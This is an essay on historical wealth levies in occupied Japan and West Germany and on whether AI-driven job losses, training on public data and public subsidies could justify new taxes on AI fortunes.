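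The postwar occupation of Japan reduced both the wealth of the families that owned the country's largest conglomerates and their control over those companies. A one-time levy in 1946 had rates ranging from 25% on modest fortunes to 90% on wealth above 15 million yen. Officials also seized the families' and their holding companies' shares, sold them to employees and the public, and barred family members from running the companies. The families received government bonds in return, but inflation soon made these almost worthless.

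The economists Chiaki Moriguchi and Emmanuel Saez estimated in 2008 that the levy took roughly 70% of the wealth of the 5,000 or so richest households. But the war had already ruined many of them. They also estimated that the real value of the largest 1% of estates fell by about 90% between 1936 and 1945, and that by 1949 it was about 97% below its 1936 level. The levy, the seizures, land reform and inflation therefore together removed about 70% of the estates' remaining value between 1945 and 1949.

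The occupation ended the founding families' power far more completely than it ended the power of big business. The families never regained control, but in the 1950s many companies from the old Mitsubishi and Sumitomo groups reunited by buying one another's shares.

Japan's parliament passed the levy, but it could hardly refuse an occupying army. In democracies, owners usually have time to fight a proposed levy or move their money. The economist Barry Eichengreen reviewed the history of such levies in 1989. In a passage quoted by *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026), a study of a French levy of 1945, he called his findings "not encouraging" for anyone who wanted to use a levy to deal with debt in present-day Europe. He treated Japan as an exception because the occupation had suspended much of ordinary democratic politics.

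West Germany's elected parliament passed a heavy levy in 1952. It took half of people's net wealth above a small exemption, to compensate those who had lost their homes and property in the war. This is a clear example of a compensatory argument winning in a democracy. But owners could pay over thirty years, many of them out of the income from their property, so the levy did not break up large fortunes.

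### Whether AI could supply a compensatory argument

Scheve and Stasavage think advocates of taxing the rich need a compensatory argument that works in peacetime. AI might provide one if voters came to believe that the government had helped AI's owners get rich at everyone else's expense. In survey experiments that Tchaouchev cites, most of which had nothing to do with war, people were more willing to support progressive taxes after reading about policies that had benefited the wealthy.

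#### Job losses

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, 71% of Americans were already worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. That October, Bernie Sanders warned in a report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, and he called for a tax on companies that replace workers.

The polls do not show whether people would blame the government. If a company replaces its accountants with software, the state has not obviously favored anyone. But in 2020 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the US taxed labor at more than 25% in the 2010s and equipment and software at only about 5%. This gave companies a reason to automate even when machines were no better than workers, so someone who lost a job to AI could fairly say that the tax system had helped to cause the loss.

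#### Public data

AI companies trained their models on text and pictures that millions of people had put online. The computer scientists Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier argued in 2023 that the companies should pay for this through an "AI Dividend", shared equally among everyone. The argument resembles the one about conscription, because nobody asked the people who posted this material whether they wanted to contribute.

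But companies took the data, not the state. The government only allowed it, for example when two federal judges ruled in 2025 that training on books without the authors' permission could be legal. The sacrifice was also tiny for most people. A novelist whose books helped train a model has a serious complaint, but someone who wrote a few restaurant reviews gave up very little compared with a conscript.

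#### Public subsidy

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that taxpayers paid for much of the risky research behind modern technology while private investors kept most of the profits. Governments also help AI companies more directly. Virginia's exemption of data centers from sales tax cost the state $928 million in the year to June 2023, according to the legislature's auditors.

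A bailout would make the case for taxing AI fortunes much simpler for voters to understand. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might guarantee loans for AI chips, then quickly said that the company was not asking for this. If AI companies borrowed heavily, failed and got public money, they would be in much the same position as the banks in Limberg's study.

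#### What such an argument could achieve

All three complaints have a more direct remedy than a wealth tax. Congress could tax software and labor equally, make companies pay for data, or end the subsidies. Scheve and Stasavage say compensatory arguments are strongest when governments cannot avoid the unfair policy, as in wars that required mass armies. The nearest equivalent for AI may be competition with China. If officials insist that national security requires subsidies and light regulation for a few companies, voters could reply that those companies' owners should repay the public. But Haffert's findings suggest that a government so anxious for investment might refuse.

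If Hemel is right about bargaining power, AI could also make such an argument less effective while making it more convincing. People who lost their jobs to AI would have a strong complaint but, as Kulveit warns, less leverage over the state. They could still vote, and AI companies need land and electricity for now, which is one reason the local votes against data centers in November 2026 matter.

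A compensatory argument also supports a different tax from the one that people worried about political power want. A compensatory tax applies to those the state has favored, and only until they have paid for the favor. In a line that Hemel quotes, Scheve and Stasavage say it is not clear why Silicon Valley should pay more tax because the government bailed out Wall Street. Virginia's exemption cost an amount equal to about 0.1% of Elon Musk's present fortune, and most of that went to other people's companies. Compensation on that scale would barely reduce the largest fortunes.

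Scheve thinks voters might support a more modest reform. His surveys found only minority support for taxes radically steeper than today's, but a good deal of support for ending cases in which the rich pay a lower rate than everyone else. People who think everybody should pay the same rate also object to those cases. Zucman's case for a 2% minimum tax rests on essentially the same objection. Most AI fortunes would probably keep growing under that tax.
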